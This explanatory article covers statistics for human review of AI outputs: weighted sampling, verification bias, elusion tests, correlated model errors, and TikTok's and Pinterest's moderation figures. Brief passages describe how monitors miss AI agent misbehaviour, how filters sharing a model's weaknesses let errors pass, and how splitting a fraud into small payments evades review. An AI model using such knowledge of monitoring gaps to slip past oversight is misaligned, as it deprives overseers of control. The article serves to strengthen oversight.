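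The approximation is poor for very small samples. The Commission's rules require at least 30 items in a sample but allow as few as three in each randomly sampled group. Three clean reviews are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%, so a group that small contributes to the overall estimate but is almost uninformative on its own.

The rule applies to a simple random sample, but people often mistakenly use it on a weighted one. If all 400 reviews had been clean, the rule would give an upper limit of 3/400, or 0.75%, which is 75 errors in 10,000 payments. But only 100 of those reviews were of $50 payments, which alone could contain 270 errors, so the limit for the whole month is about 2.7%.

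In monetary-unit sampling, when the sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the total error is three times the sampling interval. If the team found no errors in the 300 selections below the top group, it could be about 95% confident that no more than $13,500 of the $1,350,000 was overpaid.

A sample is more likely to appear clean when reviewers miss errors. If reviewers detect a fraction d of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after n clean reviews becomes 3/(d × n), so 100 clean reviews at a detection rate of 0.6 support an upper limit of 5%.

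### Measuring harmful content at Pinterest

Pinterest uses a weighted sample to estimate prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to posts violating a given policy. Violations are rare, so a random sample of posts would contain very few. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which the company has run every day for over a year.

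The system gives each post j a sampling weight:

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Cⱼ is the number of views the post received that day, and sⱼ is a risk score from the models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its policies. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the sample favours popular and risky posts, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every post's chance of selection above zero. Posts that have no score yet get a substitute, such as the day's median score.

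A post's chance of being picked on any one draw, pⱼ, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If Yⱼ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is:

Σ(CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ) / Σ(Cⱼ/pⱼ)

Both sums run over the sampled posts. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, which works on the same principle as the payment correction. With both exponents at 1, the views cancel out, and each sampled post counts roughly in proportion to 1/sⱼ. A post with a score of 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. If the low-scoring post is a violation, it can move the day's estimate as sharply as an error in a $50 payment.

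Dobi and colleagues report that adding the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone. The number of labels Pinterest needs falls by smaller factors, because the extra variation in the weights offsets some of the gain. In their simulation, the score raised the share of violations from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Matching that precision without the score would have taken roughly 3.4 times as many labels.

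Favoring high-scoring posts too strongly makes the estimate less precise. Raising γ from 1 to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but at γ = 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, even though violations had risen to a fifth of the sample. The interval widened because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated each estimate. The paper recommends the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

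#### A language model as the labeller

Pinterest has a large language model label the sampled posts, using a policy description and a prompt that its experts have reviewed. This costs about 95% less per label than human review and lets Pinterest estimate prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly, as it did with human reviewers. It typically samples 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day per policy area, enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence.

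Dobi and colleagues say the automated labels are on a par with human review, which is fair when the comparison is with one reviewer. They scored both against labels settled by policy experts. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three model calls had F1 scores 1.8 and 0.6 percentage points below those of a single trained reviewer. But three people voting scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than the single reviewer.

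The choice of model matters more. In the first policy area, the share of violations found was 14 percentage points lower for the worst model than for the single reviewer, and four points higher for the best. Changing the model could therefore shift measured prevalence even if nothing on the platform had changed, so Pinterest tests every model update against expert labels.

When violations are rare, false alarms distort measured prevalence more than missed violations do. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and the model catches 90% of violations but also wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content. Measured prevalence will be 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. If the team knows the model's detection rate r and false-alarm rate f, it can correct the measured figure m with the Rogan–Gladen formula, (m − f)/(r − f). Here that gives (0.19% − 0.1%)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%.

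To estimate r and f, people check a random part of each day's sample. The correction's accuracy depends on those checks, and estimating a small f precisely requires checking a large number of acceptable posts. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the correction only when false alarms become large relative to measured prevalence.

This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, but it adds little to human review coverage. It also doesn't stop any posts, because Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement.

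### One radiologist or two: the MASAI trial

People can also use risk scores to decide how thoroughly to review an output, rather than whether to review it. In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could identify the scans that need only one reader.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. The AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were supposed to look at these marks only after their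 own reading.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost no difference in the false-positive rate. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the difference in cancers found was smaller (6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000) and narrowly missed statistical significance.

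Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily better for patients. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

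The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did. It didn't show that AI-supported screening was better, because the difference could easily be due to chance. The subtitle of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the statistics don't support it as a general claim.

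Gommers and colleagues also found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Both percentages are shares of all cancers found at screening plus interval cancers. They imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, so most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of those might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, or never.

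Even so, this is strong evidence that people can safely review less when they use a good score to decide where to concentrate. Few organisations have tested a cut in review on 100,000 cases with random assignment and two years of follow-up.

The trial has limits as a model for other AI systems. At least one radiologist read every scan, so review coverage was 100% in both groups, and the results don't support leaving low-scoring outputs unread. Radiologists also had the AI system's marks, and the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the score. They could see each score too, which might have made them less careful with low-scoring scans. It is better to hide the score from reviewers when a sample is meant for estimating error rates.

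### When the score is wrong about where the harm lies

A weighted sample puts most of the reviewers' time into outputs where somebody expects harm. If that expectation is wrong, reviewers will spend most of their time on the wrong outputs, and high coverage of the supposedly risky ones will be falsely reassuring.

Mammography shows how this can happen even with a good score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* tested the version of the AI system used in MASAI on past scans from Norway. That version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. A newer version gave its top score to more of the cancers that radiologists were already finding (93.5%), but to no more of the interval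 cancers (44.5%).

A screening programme in which people read only the top-scoring scans would have missed more than half of the scans from women later diagnosed with interval cancers. MASAI limited that risk by having one radiologist read the lower-scoring scans. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at the time of the scan, and no score could have identified those.

How much a bad score matters depends on the purpose of the review. For estimation, a bad score makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the inclusion probabilities are known and above zero. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score in their simulation much less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the confidence interval became 63% wider. For interception, a bad score means harmful outputs go through unreviewed, and reweighting afterwards can't undo that.

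In the payments example, the score is the size of the payment. This works well for finding the money in error, since the $50 payments account for only 9% of the estimated total. But they also account for 180 of the estimated 210 errors. If each error loses a customer, whatever the amount, three-quarters of the team's reviews go to the wrong payments.

A fraudster can also easily exploit selection by size. If he tricks the agent into sending $20,000 in one payment, a person will always review it. If he takes the same sum as 400 payments of $50, each has a 1/90 chance of review. There is still a 99% chance that at least one of the 400 will be among the 100 payments chosen at random for review, but that chance falls to 36% if he stops after 40.

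The team should therefore compare what reviewers find in the low-risk group with what the score predicted. Suppose one of the two bad $50 payments went to a person under sanctions, which could bring a fine of $100,000. Multiplying that fine by 90 gives an estimate of $9 million in possible fines. The estimate is far too unstable to put in a budget, but the team shouldn't dismiss the payment as a fluke. IAASA lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest.

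It also suggests that when errors share a feature, auditors can find and examine every other item with that feature. Here, the team could use software to compare all 10,000 recipients with the sanctions list, and from then on put any payment with a possible match in the top group, whatever its size.

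## Estimating errors when people see only flagged outputs

The sanctioned payment was found because every $50 payment had some chance of review. In exception-based review, an output that no rule, model or complaint has flagged has an inclusion probability of zero. Reweighting divides by that probability, so it cannot recover the error rate of the unflagged outputs.

Suppose an AI system writes 100,000 replies to customers in a month and a filter flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers read all 2,000 and find 600 wrong. From these reviews alone, the AI system's error rate could be anything from 0.6%, if every unflagged reply is correct, to an implausible 98.6%, if every one is wrong.

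The error rate among flagged replies is 30%, but this depends on the filter as much as on the AI system. A more sensitive filter might flag 4,000 of the same replies, and reviewers might find 700 errors among them. The rate would fall to 17.5% even though the AI system had not improved. The rate could also stay at 30% while the AI system got much worse, if the filter didn't flag the new errors.

The same limit applies to AI companies' oversight of their own agents. The flagged transcripts that Anthropic's staff read can show what its monitors pick up, but not how much misbehaviour the monitors miss.

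### Sampling the unflagged outputs

The remedy is to have people read some unflagged replies, chosen at random. Suppose they read 1,000 and find five errors:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Reviewed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 600 | 5 |
| Error rate | 30% | 0.5% |
| Estimated errors | 600 | 490 |

The filter therefore caught about 600 of 1,090 errors, or 55%. Nearly half of the errors reached customers, even though the error rate among unflagged replies was only 0.5%, because unflagged replies outnumbered flagged ones 49 to 1.

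The estimate is rough because it rests on only five errors. The 95% range for the unflagged error rate is 0.16% to 1.16%, or roughly 160 to 1,140 missed errors. The filter may have caught anywhere from 34% to 79% of all errors. These figures use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is cautious and suits rates close to zero. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics* (2026), a help page for software that lawyers use to sort documents, describes the same method for the same purpose. If reviewers read 4,000 unflagged replies and found 20 errors, the range for the share of errors caught would narrow to 44–67%.

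The team can estimate that about 490 errors got through only because reviewers found five in the random sample of unflagged replies. Managers may still be tempted to drop the sample, because reviewers find an error in every three or four flagged replies but only in every 200 unflagged ones. If their manager judges them by errors found, reviewers will want to spend all their time on flagged replies.

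### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have long faced this problem when evaluating screening tests. They compare a test's results with those of a more reliable examination, such as a biopsy. But doctors seldom order a biopsy for someone whose screening test was normal, so researchers know the true condition mainly for people who tested positive. The resulting error is called verification bias.

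Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 of the 75 have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of the 40 have cancer. If researchers count only patients who had a biopsy, the scan appears to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy lowers the figure to 57%.

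The same mistake would make the filter for AI replies look much better than it is. Reviewers found 605 errors, and the filter had flagged 600 of them, so someone who forgot that most unflagged replies went unread would conclude that the filter catches 99% of errors.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales up the errors found in each group to the size of the whole group:

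Share of errors caught = (n₁e₁/v₁) / (n₁e₁/v₁ + n₂e₂/v₂)

Here n₁ is the number of flagged outputs, v₁ is the number of those that people reviewed, and e₁ is the number of errors they found. The symbols n₂, v₂ and e₂ are the same counts for unflagged outputs. For the replies, the formula gives 600 / (600 + 98,000 × 5/1,000), or 55%.

The formula assumes that, within each group, the outputs people reviewed are typical of those they didn't. A random sample guarantees this on average. Suppose reviewers had instead read 1,000 unflagged replies because customers complained about them, and found 200 errors. The formula would estimate 19,600 missed errors, which is far too high, because people complain about bad replies more than good ones. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* gives the same warning about patients whom doctors refer for further examination for reasons other than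 the test result.

Data from a French cancer institute show how far the correction can go wrong. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, examined a needle test for breast cancer. Of 771 tumours with a negative result, 139 also had their tissue examined in a laboratory, which found cancer in 24 (17%). The correction applied that rate to the other 632 tumours, which added about 109 missed cancers and lowered the estimated share of cancers that the test catches from 97.0% to 86.3%.

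That drop is probably much too large. Doctors generally ordered the laboratory examination when a scan, a physical examination or the needle test looked suspicious, so the 139 tumours were not typical. Doctors followed up another 472 of the negative tumours with imaging instead. At a rate of 17%, about 80 of those would have been cancers, but imaging found only one. Imaging is less reliable than a laboratory examination, but it probably didn't miss nearly all of the cancers.

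Even when the assumption holds, the correction is unstable if reviewers find only a few missed errors. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the scan's corrected figure rises from 57% to 77% if two, rather than five, of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan find cancer, and to 87% if only one does. They also cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected figure of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. If the 1,000 unflagged replies had contained no errors, the filter's corrected figure would also be 100%. But by the rule of three, the filter could still have missed about 290 errors and caught only 67%.

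### Selective labels in algorithmic decisions

In courts and banks, the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. He wanted to compare an AI system with the company's loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment records showed which was right. But if the officer had refused a loan that the AI system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

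Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have held, so researchers can observe outcomes that would otherwise be unknown. A team could apply the same idea to its filter. Suppose it randomly divides the 100,000 replies into two halves. In one half, the usual filter flags 1,000 replies and reviewers find 300 errors. In the other, a more sensitive filter flags 5,000 and reviewers find 450. The halves should contain about the same number of errors, so the usual filter probably catches no more than two-thirds of them.

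The comparison works only if chance decides which cases go to which judge or filter. Even then, it gives a limit rather than an exact answer, because some errors may escape both filters. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2023) set out two conditions for an exact answer. First, every kind of case must have some chance of a known outcome. Second, among cases that look alike in the records, how much the choice of judge matters must be unrelated to how likely a bad outcome is. They consider the second condition too strong for many real settings, and calculate ranges for when it fails. The exact results in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also require the first condition.

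A team that reviews AI output can usually avoid these complications by reading a random sample of unflagged replies. Each reply takes a few minutes to read, and reading it harms nobody, provided the reviewer is allowed to see the customer's data. By contrast, a judge can't release dangerous defendants at random to see what they do, and a doctor shouldn't biopsy healthy people without good reason. Contraction is more useful for old records where the unflagged outputs no longer exist but two filters once ran side by side.

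### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers in the United States routinely sample the documents their software discards. Each side in a lawsuit has to hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large company may have millions to search. Software picks out the documents likely to be relevant, and in an elusion test, people read a random sample of the rest. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Elusion corresponds to the 0.5% error rate among unflagged replies.

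The same paper describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, the number needed to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That margin is very loose when errors are rare. Two per cent of 98,000 unflagged replies is 1,960, more than three times the number of errors reviewers found among the flagged replies. A sample of 2,399 would estimate a rate near 0.5% much more precisely than that, but it is better to base the sample size on how precisely the team needs to know the share of errors caught.

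Courts accept the elusion test as normal practice but limit what else a party can demand. *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) reports an August 2026 ruling by a federal court in Washington. The parties agreed to sample documents that reviewers had marked as irrelevant, but the plaintiffs also wanted a fresh sample of documents excluded before review began. The court refused because the parties had already agreed to sample those at the start. For AI output, the excluded documents correspond to work that never reaches the filter, such as replies under 50 words that a rule exempts. If nobody samples that work, the team can't count it as checked by the filter.

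In another case, a federal court in California ruled in June 2026 that LinkedIn did not have to disclose its elusion estimates. The plaintiffs had not first shown a specific deficiency in the documents it had produced, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). The law firm welcomes the decision, but it makes a deficiency harder for plaintiffs to show, because an elusion estimate is one of the best ways to find one. Customers of an AI company have the same difficulty if the company publishes only the outputs its filter flagged.

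#### What the test assumes about reviewers

An elusion test checks only the discarded documents, so it treats people's judgments of the rest as correct. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives an example of how large the resulting error can be. People mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software discards another four million. A sample of the discards suggests that they contain 80,000 relevant documents, so the review seems to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. But samples of the documents people reviewed show that 25,000 of those marked relevant were irrelevant, and 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were relevant. The review had actually found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%.

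A comparison on real documents shows a similar gap. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a study of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, reports that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while a 24-person team using older software found 64%. ACEDS notes that the elusion test gave the team a score of 100%, because a sample of the documents the software had discarded contained nothing relevant. The software had shown the missing documents to the reviewers, who wrongly marked them as irrelevant.

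The same can happen with AI replies. Suppose a second group of reviewers rereads the 1,400 flagged replies that the first group approved, and finds another 200 errors. The estimated total is then 1,290 errors. The filter flagged 800 of those, or 62%, but the whole process stopped only 600, or 47%. The team should improve its reviewing as well as its filter.

ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken* describes a protocol from a US lawsuit over chicken prices that deals with this well. An expert reads 500 documents that reviewers marked as relevant, 500 that they marked as irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody reviewed. The documents are mixed together, and the expert doesn't know which group each came from. Someone who knows that every document came from the discard pile may expect to find nothing.

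### What each trigger misses

A filter that uses **the model's own confidence** flags outputs that the model rates as doubtful. This takes little effort and often helps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two models that grade text and report a confidence score with each grade. On most of the tests with graded scales, the less confident grades were more often wrong. But a confidence filter by definition misses errors that the model rates with high confidence. If the model has learned an outdated refund policy, it may give the wrong deadline every time and report complete confidence in it.

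A filter that uses a second model can catch those confident errors only if the second model doesn't share them. Rao and Callison-Burch took the wrong grades that each of their two grading models had given with the highest confidence, and checked how three large language models judged the same cases. For one grader, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. For the other grader, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Larger models from the same companies mostly repeated the errors too.

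Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the human grades used as the answer key, or may reflect a different reading of the scale. The result is still a concern for teams that combine the two triggers, because a confidence filter passes errors made with high confidence, and a second model seems likely to approve those same errors.

The worst model to use as a filter is one with the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or architecture, and between accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Replacing the filter with a better model may therefore catch more errors overall but still miss the shared ones.

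Errors that the filter shares with the model are also the most misleading ones to miss. Suppose a model misreads a returns policy in 400 replies and makes 200 unrelated slips. A filter built on the same model misreads the policy the same way, so it passes the 400 and flags most of the 200. Reviewers see small, unrelated mistakes and conclude that the AI system has no systematic fault.

A second model can also miss an error because it lacks the evidence, as *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found with AI judges. A filter that reads only the reply can detect a rude sentence but not a wrong delivery date. Giving it the delivery record may fix that, but it won't help with the misread policy, because the filter already has the policy text and misinterprets it.

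**Complaints and appeals** come from people, who are less likely to miss the same errors as the model. But customers complain only about errors they notice and mind. Someone who receives $90 too much has little reason to complain, and someone who gets plausible but wrong tax advice may not find out for a year. People who are ill, busy or unsure of the language may not complain at all.

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the error rate. If an AI system refuses 10,000 refund requests, 100 customers appeal and staff reverse 50 refusals, then 50% of appeals succeed, but the team knows only that at least 0.5% of all the refusals were wrong. The same caution applies to appeal reversals on social media platforms, which the content moderation example covers.

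In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the parties disagreed about how to check for documents that a search had missed. The defendants proposed to search again only if the other side reasonably believed that certain documents were missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the documents the search had left out. The plaintiffs' proposal is the better model for AI output, because people can't easily complain that something is missing if they have never seen it.

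Teams often use several triggers together. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, part of a prostate cancer screening study, extends the Begg–Greenes correction to three tests at once. To use it, a team has to log every trigger that fires on each output, including any that would have fired if the output weren't already under review. The team can then count the errors that each trigger finds and the others miss. It still has to review a random sample of the outputs that set off no trigger.

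### How a filter confirms its own blind spots

Many teams retrain their filter on reviewers' decisions. This can make a blind spot permanent. Suppose that of the 1,090 errors in the example, 660 concern prices and 430 concern deadlines:

1. In the first month, the filter flags 1,500 replies about prices, of which 500 are wrong, and 500 about deadlines, of which 100 are wrong.
2. The team retrains the filter on those reviews. Replies about prices were wrong more often, so the filter now uses all 2,000 flags on them.
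3. Reviewers find 620 errors in the second month. The error rate among flagged replies rises from 30% to 31%, and the new filter looks slightly better.
4. No reviewer has seen a reply about deadlines, so the next round of training contains none, and the filter can't learn that they have become riskier.

If deadline errors then triple to 1,290, reviewers will still find 620 errors a month, all about prices. The share of errors the filter catches will have fallen from 55% to 32% without any change in the team's figures. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged replies would contain about 13 deadline errors, enough to alert the team.

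The evidence for this loop comes mostly from simulations and from other kinds of screening. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) used records of 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Researchers could see what later happened to a child only if a call worker had decided to investigate. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained only on investigated cases did very poorly on the full range of calls, and tests on investigated cases did not reveal the problem. With the real outcomes, the training method made little difference, probably because call workers had ruled out few calls with great confidence. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much the screening leaves unobserved.

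Later simulations in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) support this. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse when the outcomes came only from cases a person had selected.

One-sided corrections can cause a related problem. *CARF* (2026) describes a model trained on 1,346 expert notes to screen scientific articles for evidence reviews. Most of the notes explained why the model had been wrong to include an article. The model learned to reconsider its initial judgments, but mainly to exclude articles. In a test it missed six eligible studies, and in four of those cases it had first reached the right answer and then changed it. A filter trained only on flagged outputs gets equally one-sided corrections, because reviewers can identify unnecessary flags but never see the outputs it should have flagged.

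*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that when software automatically acts on an AI judge's unreliable reports, the results can be worse than if it had done nothing. It recommends checking repairs with something outside the correction loop. Random human review can serve as that check, as long as the reviewers don't see the filter's verdict first. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which a person and an AI judge label each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, a second reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning.

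The team should add the random reviews, with their inclusion probabilities, to the filter's training data, but hold some reviews back. If it trains the filter on every error that random review finds, it will have no independent errors left to test the new version on.

### Reporting flagged and random review separately

In the example, people reviewed 3,000 of 100,000 replies, so review coverage was 3%. That figure is correct but hides two very different kinds of review. Adding up the errors is worse, because 605 errors in 3,000 reviews suggests that 20% of replies are wrong, when the best estimate is 1.1%. A clear report would give the two kinds of review their own columns:

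| | Flagged review | Random review |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from | 2,000 replies that the filter flagged | 98,000 replies that it did not |
| Coverage of that group | 100% | 1.0% |
| Share of all replies | 2% | 1% |
| Errors found | 600 | 5 |
| What the figures support | 600 errors intercepted, if review came before sending | About 490 errors missed (160 to 1,140) |

Below the table, the team can state that the filter caught an estimated 55% of errors (34% to 79%) and that the overall error rate was about 1.1% (0.8% to 1.7%). Reviews that follow a complaint belong in the flagged column or in a separate column. If a randomly chosen reply also drew a complaint, it should stay in the random column, because removing it would make the unflagged replies look better than they are.

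The report should also name the filter's version and threshold, since a change in either can suddenly shift the flagged error rate. A team that adjusts its filter often may prefer to draw the random sample from all 100,000 replies. Only about 20 of the 1,000 sampled replies would then be ones that reviewers were going to read anyway, and the team could compare the resulting error rate from month to month even when the filter changes.

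## Worked example: automated content moderation

Social media companies have to publish far more about their automated decisions than most businesses that use AI. The output to count is the moderation decision, such as removing a video, limiting who can see it or leaving it up. An EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation twice a year and describe the teams that do it. They must also send a record of each decision to restrict content or an account to a public database, which the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes as almost real-time. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that each record classifies the decision as not automated, partially automated or fully automated.

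The DSA sets no minimum for human review. According to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, the law has no specific rules on moderation resources and allows automation if platforms are open about its use and accuracy. However, platforms should have qualified staff for their complaint systems. The law is therefore stricter about having people handle complaints than about having them make the first decision.

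### TikTok's figures since 2023

TikTok's software checks each upload before anyone except the uploader can see it. If the software finds a likely violation, it removes the upload or passes it to a moderator. TikTok says in its report on the last quarter of 2023 that it reserves automatic removal for the clearest cases. Moderators also handle appeals, user reports and videos that reach a certain number of views.

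Since then, TikTok has cut its EU moderators by about two-fifths, and software now makes most removals alone:

| Period | Moderators for the EU | Items removed | Removed without human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 6,287 | 12.8 million (three months) | 49% |
| January to June 2024 | 6,354 | Over 22 million | 80% (videos only) |
| July to December 2024 | 5,807 | 22.7 million | – |
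| January to June 2025 | – | 27.8 million | – |
| July to December 2025 | – | About 112 million | 93.8% |
| January to June 2026 | 3,738 | About 104 million | 94.1% |

TikTok's EU users grew from about 150 million in October 2024 to 189 million by August 2026, and the number of users per moderator more than doubled, from roughly 24,000 to 51,000. The latest row comes from *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (Hutchinson, 2026), and the row before it comes from Social Media Today. The 2024 staffing figures come from *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* (Mobile Marketing Reads).

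The earlier automation shares are not strictly comparable with the later ones. The 49% is 6.34 million automatic removals divided by 12.84 million removals under TikTok's community guidelines. The 80% comes from TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2024), which covers only videos and gives a figure of 62% for "last year". Still, if every non-automatic removal involved a person, human review coverage of removals fell from about 51% to 6% in two and a half years.

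### The effect of counting comments

TikTok's reported removals quadrupled from the first half of 2025 to the second. Its *Digital Services Act* (2025), published in August, gives 27.8 million for the first half, counting only violations of the community guidelines. The second-half figure of 112 million also includes advertisements, shop listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Advertisements can't explain much of the increase, since TikTok removed only 1.5 million of them in the second half of 2024.

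Comments are short and numerous, so software probably removes nearly all the offending ones by itself. That could raise the automation share without any change in how TikTok treats videos. Suppose comments made up the entire increase of 84.2 million items, and software removed 98.4% of them without review. The automation share for everything else could then have been 80%, the same as for videos in early 2024, and the overall share would still be 93.8%.

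A worldwide figure that covers only videos suggests a real but smaller rise. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos, 152.6 million (87%) of them by software. The EU share may differ, but the 87% is more comparable to the earlier 80% than a figure that includes comments.

TikTok removed about 6.5 million items that software had not removed automatically in the last three months of 2023, and about 6.1 million in the first six months of 2026. The monthly rate of removals by people therefore fell by more than half, even with comments added to the count, which can only increase it. These figures don't measure all the work moderators did, because they also reviewed items they decided to leave up.

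### Content that stays up

The 93.8% is a share of removals, so it excludes decisions to keep content up, which are the great majority. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in late 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, which implies some 35 billion uploads in three months.

People could have removed at most 22.7 million of those videos. If they also checked and left up nine videos for each one they removed, they would have reviewed about 227 million, or 0.65% of uploads. That ratio is a guess, but coverage would stay below 7% even at 99 to one.

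Coverage weighted by views could be much higher, because TikTok has people check popular videos. TikTok could show how well this works by publishing the share of views that went to videos a person had checked and how many of those views came before the check.

### How TikTok measures accuracy

In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, TikTok said that "97.6% of automated enforcement decisions" in the second half of 2025 had been confirmed as correct. Software made about 105 million of the 112 million removals in that period. If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

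*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports for that period, the first reports to follow a common EU template. In TikTok's report, the software's precision (the share of its removals that were right) is 97.6%, its recall (the share of violating content that it caught) is 93.8%, and its overall accuracy is 91.8%.

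These three figures suggest that TikTok measured them almost entirely on content that it had removed. Out of 1,000 violating items, software with a recall of 93.8% catches 938 and misses 62. With a precision of 97.6%, it also removes about 23 acceptable items. If these 1,023 items are the whole data set, overall accuracy is 938/1,023, or 91.7%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. If the data had included 1,000 more items that the software correctly left alone, accuracy would have been 95.8%.

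The 62 "missed" items were therefore probably ones that moderators removed. That would also explain why recall equals the share of removals made without human review. If so, the three figures would leave out any violation that neither software nor people found, so they would not measure how much harmful content TikTok leaves up.

Other platforms seem to have used very different data. Facebook reported accuracy of 100% and recall of 52%, while YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9% and recall of 0.15% for users' content. Accuracy can be high despite low recall when the data include a large amount of acceptable content. For example, software that removed nothing would be more than 99% accurate on a platform where fewer than 1% of posts broke the rules. It would therefore be a mistake to rank platforms by their published accuracy.

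#### Changes in the definition

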